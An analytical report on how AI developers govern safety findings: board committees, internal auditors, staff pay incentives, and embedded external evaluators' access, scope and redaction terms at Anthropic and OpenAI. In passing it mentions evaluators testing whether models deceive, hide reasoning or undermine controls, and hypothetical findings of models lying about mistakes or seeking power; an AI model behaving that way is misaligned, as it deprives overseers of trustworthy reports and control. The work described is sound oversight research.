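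Paul Christiano, who was on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that humans might irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also joined the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and is a non-voting observer on the board of its commercial arm, according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

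Christiano's appointment helps because part-time directors usually can't easily tell when a technical explanation is bad. A safety researcher with an alarming result now has at least one person on the committee who will probably understand it and want to hear it. But Christiano needs colleagues to agree with him before the committee can reverse anything, and he only hears about a disputed finding if it reaches the committee. He asks the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" rather than by who sits on their boards.

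The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends a bigger change, advising OpenAI to "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group". The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its index combines the grades that seven outside experts gave nine companies, based on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. OpenAI's published defence of leadership's ability to override the group, given in 2025, is that the group should not be able to "filibuster" a decision.

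The reviewers are right about the problem, but a binding vote would not fix it by itself. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. If the group could block a release, the leadership would have a much stronger reason to appoint people who wouldn't, and within a year it could replace anyone who did. A binding vote would need longer terms and a rule that only the board can remove a member. There is also a reasonable argument for leaving the final decision with someone who answers for the whole company, including for harm that a withheld model might have prevented.

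A smaller change might achieve most of what the reviewers want. The leadership could keep its power to override the group, as long as it sent its written reasons and the group's unedited recommendation to the Safety and Security Committee several days before the release. The committee, which can already reverse a decision, would then know when there was an override to consider.

Constantin reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

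### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic gives much of the responsibility to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, interprets the safety policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the developers' published frameworks. The chief executive makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next.

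Having one responsible officer makes it clear whom to convince and whom to blame, but an employee may have to report a breach of the policy to the person who approved the breach. Anthropic has partly dealt with this by letting employees report to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and by having a board member receive complaints about the officer's own conduct.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The trust is a body of outsiders that can choose and remove a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. The two executives send both bodies their decision, the risk report behind it and the internal feedback. The institute could not establish whether either body can veto the decision. But both must explicitly approve the risk report when Anthropic's reason for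 going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its model adds little to the danger competitors already pose.

That exception is well chosen, because a company can make the argument about competitors at almost any time, and the argument grows more tempting as competition increases. But the rule only works if the executives admit how much they rely on that argument. If they write that the safeguards are adequate and mention competitors in passing, the decision stays with them.

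The trust's influence over a single safety finding is indirect. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement. Trustees can replace directors who ignore safety, but that is slow compared with a model release, which takes days. The trust is better placed to influence Anthropic's long-term direction than to stop a sceptical executive from dismissing one researcher's result.

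Google DeepMind spreads responsibility so widely that it is hard to tell who holds it. An earlier version of its safety framework mentioned several councils that could review the company's response to a dangerous capability, including its own AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The April 2026 version leaves the decision to the "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommends a clear decision-maker, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

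Several councils could be harder to pressure than one officer, and Google may have clear internal rules that it has not published. The institute relies mostly on public documents and admits that it can't verify what companies tell it. Even so, a researcher who disagrees with a decision needs to know who made it, as does an outsider checking whether anyone told that person about the danger.

Meta's Chief AI Officer supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries out the risk assessments. Meta deploys a model only with the Chief AI Officer's approval. The person with the most to gain from a release therefore manages the person who assesses it. Meta's board oversees compliance, but Meta's framework gives it no stated power over deployment. As of June 2026, xAI's framework did not identify who makes deployment decisions.

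### The case for internal audit

None of these advisory bodies provides an independent check on its own work. Schuett argues that developers should fill this gap with internal auditors who report to the board. He wants them to ask which dangers nobody has tested for, whether laboratory results predict how a model behaves in use, and whether testers are interpreting results too favorably. The auditors could also attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether people follow the safety framework in substance or only as a formality.

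Schuett's second argument comes from OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, who soon returned. Some directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them. Schuett treats those reports cautiously, since many details remain private, and doesn't claim that an auditor would have prevented the crisis. But an auditor would have given the directors another source of information. Without one, a board that distrusts its chief executive has few options besides accepting his account or firing him.

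Internal auditors could also receive complaints. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model seeks power, and a research lead who threatens to fire her if she speaks up. The engineer could take her evidence to an auditor, who could take it to the board without sending dangerous details outside the company. Schuett acknowledges that this would be an unusual job for internal auditors. The engineer would also have to believe that they were independent.

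Schuett concedes that managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Audits also cause delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit might have added weeks or months. He argues that rushing is expensive too, citing the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. This example is weak because an auditor looking for catastrophic risks probably wouldn't have cared whether Bard got its facts right. He argues more convincingly that a flawed risk assessment is worth repeating even if the company loses some sales as a result.

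The hardest problem may be finding suitable people, since few candidates know both AI and internal auditing. Schuett suggests hiring some people from each field and training them in the other. An auditor who can't follow the technical argument will rely on the safety team's account of its own work instead of checking it independently.

### What internal auditors would do

Gomez and colleagues' design study describes what such a team would look like in practice. It uses examples from other industries but includes no trial at an AI developer. The EU's code of practice already asks signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how they manage serious risks, but lets them choose how.

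An audit can examine a company's models, the systems around them or its governance. A model audit checks whether the tests for dangerous abilities are sound and whether the safeguards work under attack. It gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive, can delay a release and goes out of date as soon as someone finds a new way around the safeguards. An audit of the surrounding systems covers areas such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. It can show whether the company would notice an attack, but not how often attacks succeed. A governance audit checks whether the right people make decisions with the right information.

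Governance audits are the cheapest and their results last longest, but they can be badly misleading. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and its procedures for incidents before attackers in 2017 exploited known flaws that it had failed to fix. To find out whether anyone has overruled a safety finding, an auditor would need to combine the levels of audit. She could pick a few worrying results from the raw test records and follow each one through the drafts to the report that the chief executive read. If the description of a result becomes milder at every stage, she can ask who changed it and what new evidence they had.

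Companies also have to decide who employs the auditors. In-house staff know the company and can look at sensitive material without taking it off the premises, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, though it may also sell the developer other services. It also needs access to secrets the developer may be unwilling to share. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced team, moved to a mix of in-house and outside staff, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

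Gomez and colleagues prefer that AI developers combine a permanent chief audit executive inside the company with outside specialists brought in when necessary. This seems right, provided that the board controls the chief audit executive's job. The executive chooses the specialists and decides how much they see, so managers who capture the executive also capture the specialists.

The usual timetable for audits is too slow for AI. Internal auditors typically look at high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between annual audits. Even an unscheduled "rapid" review takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases. Automated checks could run continuously, but someone would have to verify that they work. More frequent audits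 would also take safety researchers away from testing models to answer auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest auditing governance annually, with more frequent audits only where the risk is high or changes quickly.

How much the auditors learn depends on what they may look at. The paper sorts this information into four kinds:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts, policies and board minutes, describes how the company means to run things.
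- Procedural information covers the design of its tests and controls.
- Operational information comes from interviews, incident records and watching people work.
- Technical information includes test results, system logs and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and would let a thief run it.

Both the risk of a damaging leak and the value of the evidence about what really happens rise roughly in that order. Boeing had written procedures for its 737 MAX aircraft, but auditors who examined the actual work found that people systematically failed to follow them. Auditors who saw only an AI developer's policies could not tell whether its staff followed them. The paper proposes giving auditors sensitive material in stages, in secure rooms and for limited periods, and having them say plainly when missing evidence means that they can offer only limited assurance. A head of research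 should have no say in which records the auditors see, since the records that show pressure on the testers may be his own messages.

### Shares, bonuses and dismissal

Better reporting lines may not help much if safety staff still profit from an early release. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million of shares and blocking a release would lower their price by 3%. Blocking it would cost her $60,000. If releasing the model adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless, her expected loss from releasing it is $20,000, so she would be better off financially if she allowed the release.

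Owning more shares strengthens her financial incentive but doesn't change which decision it favours. Let S be the value of her shares, d the fraction they lose if she blocks the release, and p the added chance of a disaster that wipes them out. She gains from the release whenever pS < dS, or p < d. In the example, she would accept an added chance of disaster of up to 3%, while the people who might die in it would presumably want a much lower limit.

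For most staff, the threat of dismissal probably matters more than the share price. One tester's finding rarely moves a company's value, but her manager can dismiss her for not fitting in. Companies commonly hand over shares in instalments, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. If she has yet to receive half of her $2 million in shares, losing her job costs her $1 million as well as her salary.

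A company could pay its safety staff entirely in cash. Replacing $400,000 a year in shares for each of 50 people would take $20 million a year. Most of this is not an extra cost, because giving away shares also costs the existing owners something. But staff who expect the shares to rise will want more than $400,000 to give them up, and a 25% premium would add $5 million a year. Developers of the most advanced models could afford that, but they might find it harder to stop their best safety researchers from moving to teams that still offered shares. Paying in cash also would not protect anyone from dismissal.

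The company could address that fear by letting safety staff keep their remaining shares after a dismissal, unless a board committee finds misconduct. If it dismissed two such people a year, each with $1 million still to come, this would cost $2 million a year, and some of the money would go to people who deserved to lose their jobs. The company could also ban bonuses for meeting release dates and have the committee approve the pay of the head of safety, which would take little more than the directors' time. I would start with those measures because they are cheap and work even if nobody can measure the quality of the safety work.

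The EU's code of practice lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking among its examples of a healthy risk culture. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers, the entries under that heading cover complaint channels and safety teams, but not pay.

The overseers may also have a financial stake in the company, though Anthropic's trustees do not. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose holding in the commercial company was worth about $130 billion in October 2025 and grows if the company reaches a certain valuation. The foundation plans to spend its money on good causes, including curing diseases. Without wanting any personal gain, a director on the committee could sincerely believe that delaying a model will lead to deaths because the foundation will have less to give away.

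### Pressure from the board

Reporting to a board does not always make people more candid. In *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) ran an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. They varied the level of fraud risk and whether the auditors reported to management or to the board's audit committee. The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the committee, and they rated the risk lower when reporting to the committee than to management.

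This result is the opposite of what advocates of board reporting would hope for, but it makes sense. An auditor who tells a manager about a problem gives him a chance to fix it quietly, while telling the board exposes a manager she still has to work with. The experiment concerned fraud in ordinary companies, and a safety researcher who fears a catastrophe may be more willing to report a problem than an auditor judging a hypothetical case. The researcher may also be less sure of her evidence, which would make a softer report easier to justify.

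Real auditors describe pressure too. For *The Politics of Internal Auditing*, Rittenberg and Miller (2015) surveyed nearly 500 chief audit executives in North America. Of these, 55% said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said that someone had told them not to audit a high-risk area. Seniority and professional rules about independence therefore don't prevent such requests, though the survey doesn't show how often the executives gave in or how much worse things would have been without a board's support.

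Reporting to the board therefore mostly shifts the pressure on the chief auditor. It is well worth doing because it takes away a manager's power to dismiss her or cut her pay. But he can still be slow to send records, complain to directors that she doesn't understand the technology, or make life unpleasant for the staff who help her. The directors add pressure of their own, since they may later have to explain any finding they have read. Regular private meetings between the auditor and the committee would make bringing bad news more routine and let her raise a doubt before she has to accuse anyone.

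## What outside auditors may see, ask and publish

External auditors see only what a company agrees to show them. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to host embedded evaluators, external auditors who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. He said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for its own evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

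The contracts were harder to agree on. Two people cited by The Indian Express say that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position. Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had previously worked with had controlled their own methods and conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but had not asked to approve the full text of reports.

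Even that would be a large change from the contracts of a year earlier. OpenAI published excerpts from them in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Outside testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and both the contract terms and the results of tests on unreleased models were confidential. A tester who asked for a record and didn't get it may have been unable to tell anyone, even in general terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models but still approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

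### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun work under the new arrangement, and OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November. The table compares these with Anthropic's two other partnerships. A dash marks an unclear term.

| Company and evaluator | Duration | Systems seen | Staff contact | Payment | Approval of evaluators | Redaction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
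| Anthropic, METR | From October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Anthropic encourages staff to share | None | Anthropic picks the organisation | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | METR can object in public |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | Review of one report | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons | — | — | Anthropic picks the organisation | Anthropic must approve publication | — |
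| Anthropic, Accenture | Investment over five years | Details unsettled | Anthropic has promised direct conversations | Anthropic pays | Anthropic picks the organisation | Unsettled | — |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Four months | Agreed models, periods and questions | Staff on OpenAI's list | — | OpenAI picks the organisation | Confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable | — |
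| OpenAI, METR | — | Records and saved models from one large training run | — | None | OpenAI picks the organisation | — | — |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Researchers OpenAI approves | None, but OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI approves each person | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI's executives and a board committee |
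| OpenAI, Goodfire | — | The inner workings of models during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | — | OpenAI picks the organisation | — | — |

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, where it has six people who use Anthropic's hardware and office space.

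Accenture's terms are less certain. Anthropic promised it access "comparable to an employee's" in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) but said that many details were still open. A month later, Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### Choosing the evaluator and the question

Both companies choose who examines them. OpenAI also approves each member of the team from Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the company can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are all good reasons to reject someone, but OpenAI could also cite confidentiality to reject a researcher whose last report embarrassed it.

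According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

The company and the evaluator then agree on what to investigate. Apollo may investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, but only for models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). METR has a narrower scope but more freedom within it. It can set its own priorities while it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of its models for faults such as deception. It can request more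 access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

The company's most powerful control over an audit is probably its say in the scope, because readers can't easily see what was excluded. Transluce will say in its report if OpenAI withholds a record it asks for, but the report need not mention a subject the two sides never agreed to examine. The work announced for 2026 largely leaves out whether managers soften or ignore safety findings, the subject that mattered most in the disputes over internal reporting. In 2027, Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

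Suppose an OpenAI engineer noticed in May that a model was hiding part of its reasoning during training, and she wants Apollo to know. If the agreed period begins in July, Apollo can't open the May records, even with her help. It would have to ask OpenAI to widen the scope, and to make a convincing request it would have to explain why it wants those records.

### What evaluators can open

OpenAI says evaluators get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this access depends on "what each evaluation needs". Apollo's access includes code, training data and the logs of certain training processes. OpenAI may withhold some of this material because of security, intellectual property or technical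 difficulty, but it has agreed not to hide data simply because it is unfavourable.

Transluce can read the raw chains of thought of a handful of models, meaning the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It can also see selected tests, many transcripts of past runs, and documents that set out OpenAI's case for a model's safety. Outsiders have rarely seen such material, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

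METR's embedded team at Anthropic can by default see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because METR may also work for competitors, but says it will generally try to share design details, after an internal check, when the stakes justify it. The team works separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

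The difference matters most for things nobody thought to ask about. An Anthropic researcher who is worried about an old test can point METR to the file. At OpenAI, such a file may be outside the agreed material, in which case the researcher can only describe it from memory.

In a Boise State Public Radio report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says nobody in OpenAI's programme can read the company's internal Slack messages. A finished test report contains the result everyone settled on, but the messages might show that a tester first called that result alarming and a manager talked her out of it. They would also contain much about other projects and people's private lives, so a company has good reasons not to hand over all of them. It could let evaluators search the messages about an agreed model after a lawyer removes privileged ones.

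Auditors also have limited time. Apollo's six people have four months, or two years of one person's work if they all work full-time. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December and running into the holidays. It still has far more time than SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model, but it might wait a week for a decision on each request for more access.

### Staff lists and attestation

Apollo can talk freely only to employees on a list that OpenAI draws up. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

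Such a list helps evaluators find people who know the subject. Those people also know that they may talk, so an engineer on the list can answer Apollo's questions without wondering whether each answer will get her fired. That is useful in a company that had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information.

The rule nearly bars engineers who are not on the list from helping discreetly. Suppose ten of the 40 people who worked on a training run are on the list, and only one of the 40 noticed something wrong. The chance that she is on the list is one in four if OpenAI chose the ten without regard to their opinions, and lower if managers prefer people who speak well of the project. She can approach Apollo herself, but OpenAI will then learn that she did, and the people who most need a private conversation are those whose managers don't know they are worried.

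Under the rule thezvi quotes, Apollo may not publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees, even permitted ones, unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement called an attestation. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The engineer might tell Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two days. Apollo would look for the gap in the monitoring logs. If it found one, it could publish the finding without relying on her. If the logs were outside its scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor had been off. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that it had declined to confirm something, but presumably not what.

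There is a reasonable case for attestation. People misremember, repeat gossip and misunderstand other teams' work, and a company shouldn't have to see an employee's guess published as fact. Requiring a formal statement also makes someone at the company check the claim. But it lets the company under examination decide which of its employees' remarks become usable evidence. A request for attestation can also expose the source. For example, if only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could quickly work out who mentioned it.

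Under this rule, an employee can help the evaluator most by pointing to records rather than giving her own account. Telling Apollo to "look at the logs for the second week of August" is safer and more useful than describing at length what happened, provided that Apollo is allowed to open those logs.

The right to report a refusal is more useful when refusals are common. One declined attestation could easily concern a real trade secret, but if OpenAI declined nine out of ten, readers would suspect other reasons, and OpenAI would know that in advance. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of requests and refusals even when it can't describe any of them.

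Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. This removes a cautious employee's first obstacle, because she doesn't need to be on a list of people allowed to talk to METR, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. METR has asked developers in general to allow private interviews, and during the autumn's negotiations the parties discussed having company employees watch embedded teams as they worked. An employee is unlikely to criticise her manager in front of a colleague from his department.

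### Redaction and the missing evidence

In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published. This is sensible for a flaw that criminals could use the next day. But if the finding is about how the company decided on a release, there may be nothing to fix, and a delay could keep the finding quiet until customers already have the model.

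The company can also remove things, and METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much. That work began before the new embedded programme and was separate from it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October and held some 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

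Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say the company removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. They could still share their highest-level conclusions and disclose when a finding depended on redacted information. They also published a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

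Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster too, which would make the risks worse. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

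The safety argument is plausible here because METR was studying what makes AI research faster, and a detailed answer would help anyone who wanted to speed up their own. But the same passage can be both dangerous and valuable, and readers can't tell which was the reason for a particular cut. They must also trust METR's judgment, although its own staff partly disagreed about the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

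Still, METR had seen private material that let it check Anthropic's public claims. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic also judged the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator who had read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect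 this.

The October agreement should give METR more freedom to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. How much this improves on the earlier terms depends on the categories. If "training methods" is one of them, a report on the speed of research could again lose much of the same evidence.

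Redaction can make it easier for an employee to help an evaluator. If she knows that the company can remove a trade secret from the report, she can explain how something really works without fearing that a competitor will learn it. A company with no right to redact would probably restrict the conversations instead. Anthropic has mostly chosen to give METR wide access and redact the report at the end. OpenAI restricts what Apollo can look at, whom it can talk to and what supporting evidence it can publish.

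### Transluce's route to the board

Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the report before release and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which include at least one of the models it will test.

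The bar on publishing results about internal-only models is the more serious restriction. A company's most capable model is often unreleased, and its staff may already be using it to write code or run experiments. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives its users while a released one does not, the public report will contain only the reassuring result about the released model. Transluce can warn readers about the restriction, but the warning would be the same whatever it found, so readers couldn't learn of the deception from it.

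Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. If Transluce found that an internal test misses deception, managers would have no chance to soften that finding before the committee saw it.

The same committee hears appeals. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it starts with its contact at the company and can then go to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The published terms don't set a deadline for an answer, which is a weakness in a six-week project. If a dispute over one set of transcripts takes three weeks, Transluce loses half its time even if it wins. A rule that evaluators get disputed material unless the committee objects within two working days would put the burden of delay on the company.

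For an engineer with a worrying result about an internal-only model, this route may be worth more than publication. The directors will read about the result if Transluce confirms it, though she can't expect to see it in Transluce's report. She has to trust the directors to act, because Transluce can't make the result public if they don't.

### Does the access match the pledge?

Critics say that outside auditors get far less access than employees, at least at OpenAI. Von Arx points out that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. An auditor who can speak only with approved staff and can't use Slack sees much less than an employee does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company has the final say over much of the investigation and can set different terms for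 each evaluator. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises are public.

In October, METR had described what it would ideally want from a developer, including access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment at OpenAI would be less extensive than METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord on outside assessment, without mentioning Altman's more demanding pledge.

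OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, says evaluators are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This access also creates a real security risk, because evaluators could leak the company's secrets to a rival, deliberately or through carelessness with a laptop. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another target.

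These are good reasons to start small, but the access still isn't like an employee's. Anthropic faces the same risk of leaks and lack of standards, yet it gave METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI's position would have been easier to defend if it had said that Altman promised too much, then published dates for adding staff interviews, messages and unreleased models. Anthropic hasn't given all its evaluators what Amodei described either. SecureBio, for example, needs permission to publish, so it is hard to describe it as free from editorial control.

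There are also more standards than OpenAI suggests. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent assessments. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If every evaluator did so, readers could quickly see which teams chose their own questions and which worked from a list. Developers don't have to accept the conditions, so for now AEF-1 is more useful for exposing bad arrangements than for preventing them. A developer could change that by promising to publish its reasons whenever it offers an evaluator less than the minimum.

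### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator with full access may still go easy on a company that pays it. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, and that work would become harder if its evaluators announced that the tools were unsafe.

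On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted to ban evaluators that AI companies own or govern, evaluators that do other significant business with those companies, and any payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business, unless its work with Anthropic's tools is small. Nothing public suggests that its fee depends on what it finds, though it presumably hopes for a renewed contract.

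In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, and its size could make it harder to bully than a small nonprofit. But Faculty, the Accenture business that will do the work, may be more reluctant to lose its largest projects.

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives and is funded by donations, though it gets free use of the companies' models. Its critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing payment doesn't remove those ties. The people who understand these models well enough to examine them have often worked, studied or lived with the people who build them, and disclosing such ties is probably the best anyone can do in the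 short run.

Goodfire, a laboratory that studies the inner workings of AI models, is close to an ordinary supplier to OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in fixing models, though it will also publish some. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

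The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from pollution audits of factories. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to be audited, but each normally chose and paid its own auditor. For about half of them, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

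Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The last result is the most encouraging, because the plants evidently could have polluted less before and did so once auditors reported more honestly.

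The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether random assignment, the central pool or the repeated measurements caused most of the effect. AI developers would find the pool easiest to copy. Anthropic already says that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Companies could pay into a fund that chose the evaluators, so that no evaluator would depend for its next contract on the company it had just examined. Random assignment is harder, since only a few organisations have the necessary skills and some of them specialise. SecureBio, for example, would be a poor choice to study whether a model deceives its developers.

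Repeating the measurements may be the hardest part. Anyone with the right instrument can retest a chimney the same afternoon, but a second team repeating an AI assessment would need the same models, records and interviews, and the company would have to trust twice as many outsiders with its secrets. To reduce the work, the second team could repeat only a random fifth of the evaluator's tests, without telling the evaluator beforehand which ones. This would catch careless or dishonest testing, but it wouldn't reveal questions that the company had kept out of the assessment's scope.

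## What safety staff may tell outsiders

An employee who knows what her company left out of an assessment could tell the evaluator. Whether she can do so safely depends on whom she tells, what she tells them and whether the company asked her to.

Suppose a tester at an AI developer finds that a new model lies about its mistakes. If an external auditor asks her about this in an interview the company arranged, answering is part of her job. The company has released her from confidentiality, but only for the subjects it agreed to discuss. If the auditor then asks about a different model, she has to decline or ask for permission.

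A safety employee might approach an auditor without being asked. A typical confidentiality agreement treats that much like telling any other outsider, even if the auditor works in the company's offices. The company can change this by inviting such conversations, as Anthropic has done for METR. At OpenAI, Apollo Research has to involve the company if someone who isn't on the approved list gets in touch.

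A member of the safety staff could report to a regulator or speak publicly. A company can't lawfully enforce a confidentiality agreement against certain reports to government, but in the United States an employee who speaks to the press does so mostly at their own risk.

| What she does | What confidentiality usually forbids | Protection in California | Protection in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an external auditor as part of her job | Anything beyond what the company authorised | No specific protection | None, unless the auditor runs the company's reporting channel |
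| Raises a concern with an auditor unasked | Any non-public information, unless the company invites it | No specific protection | The same |
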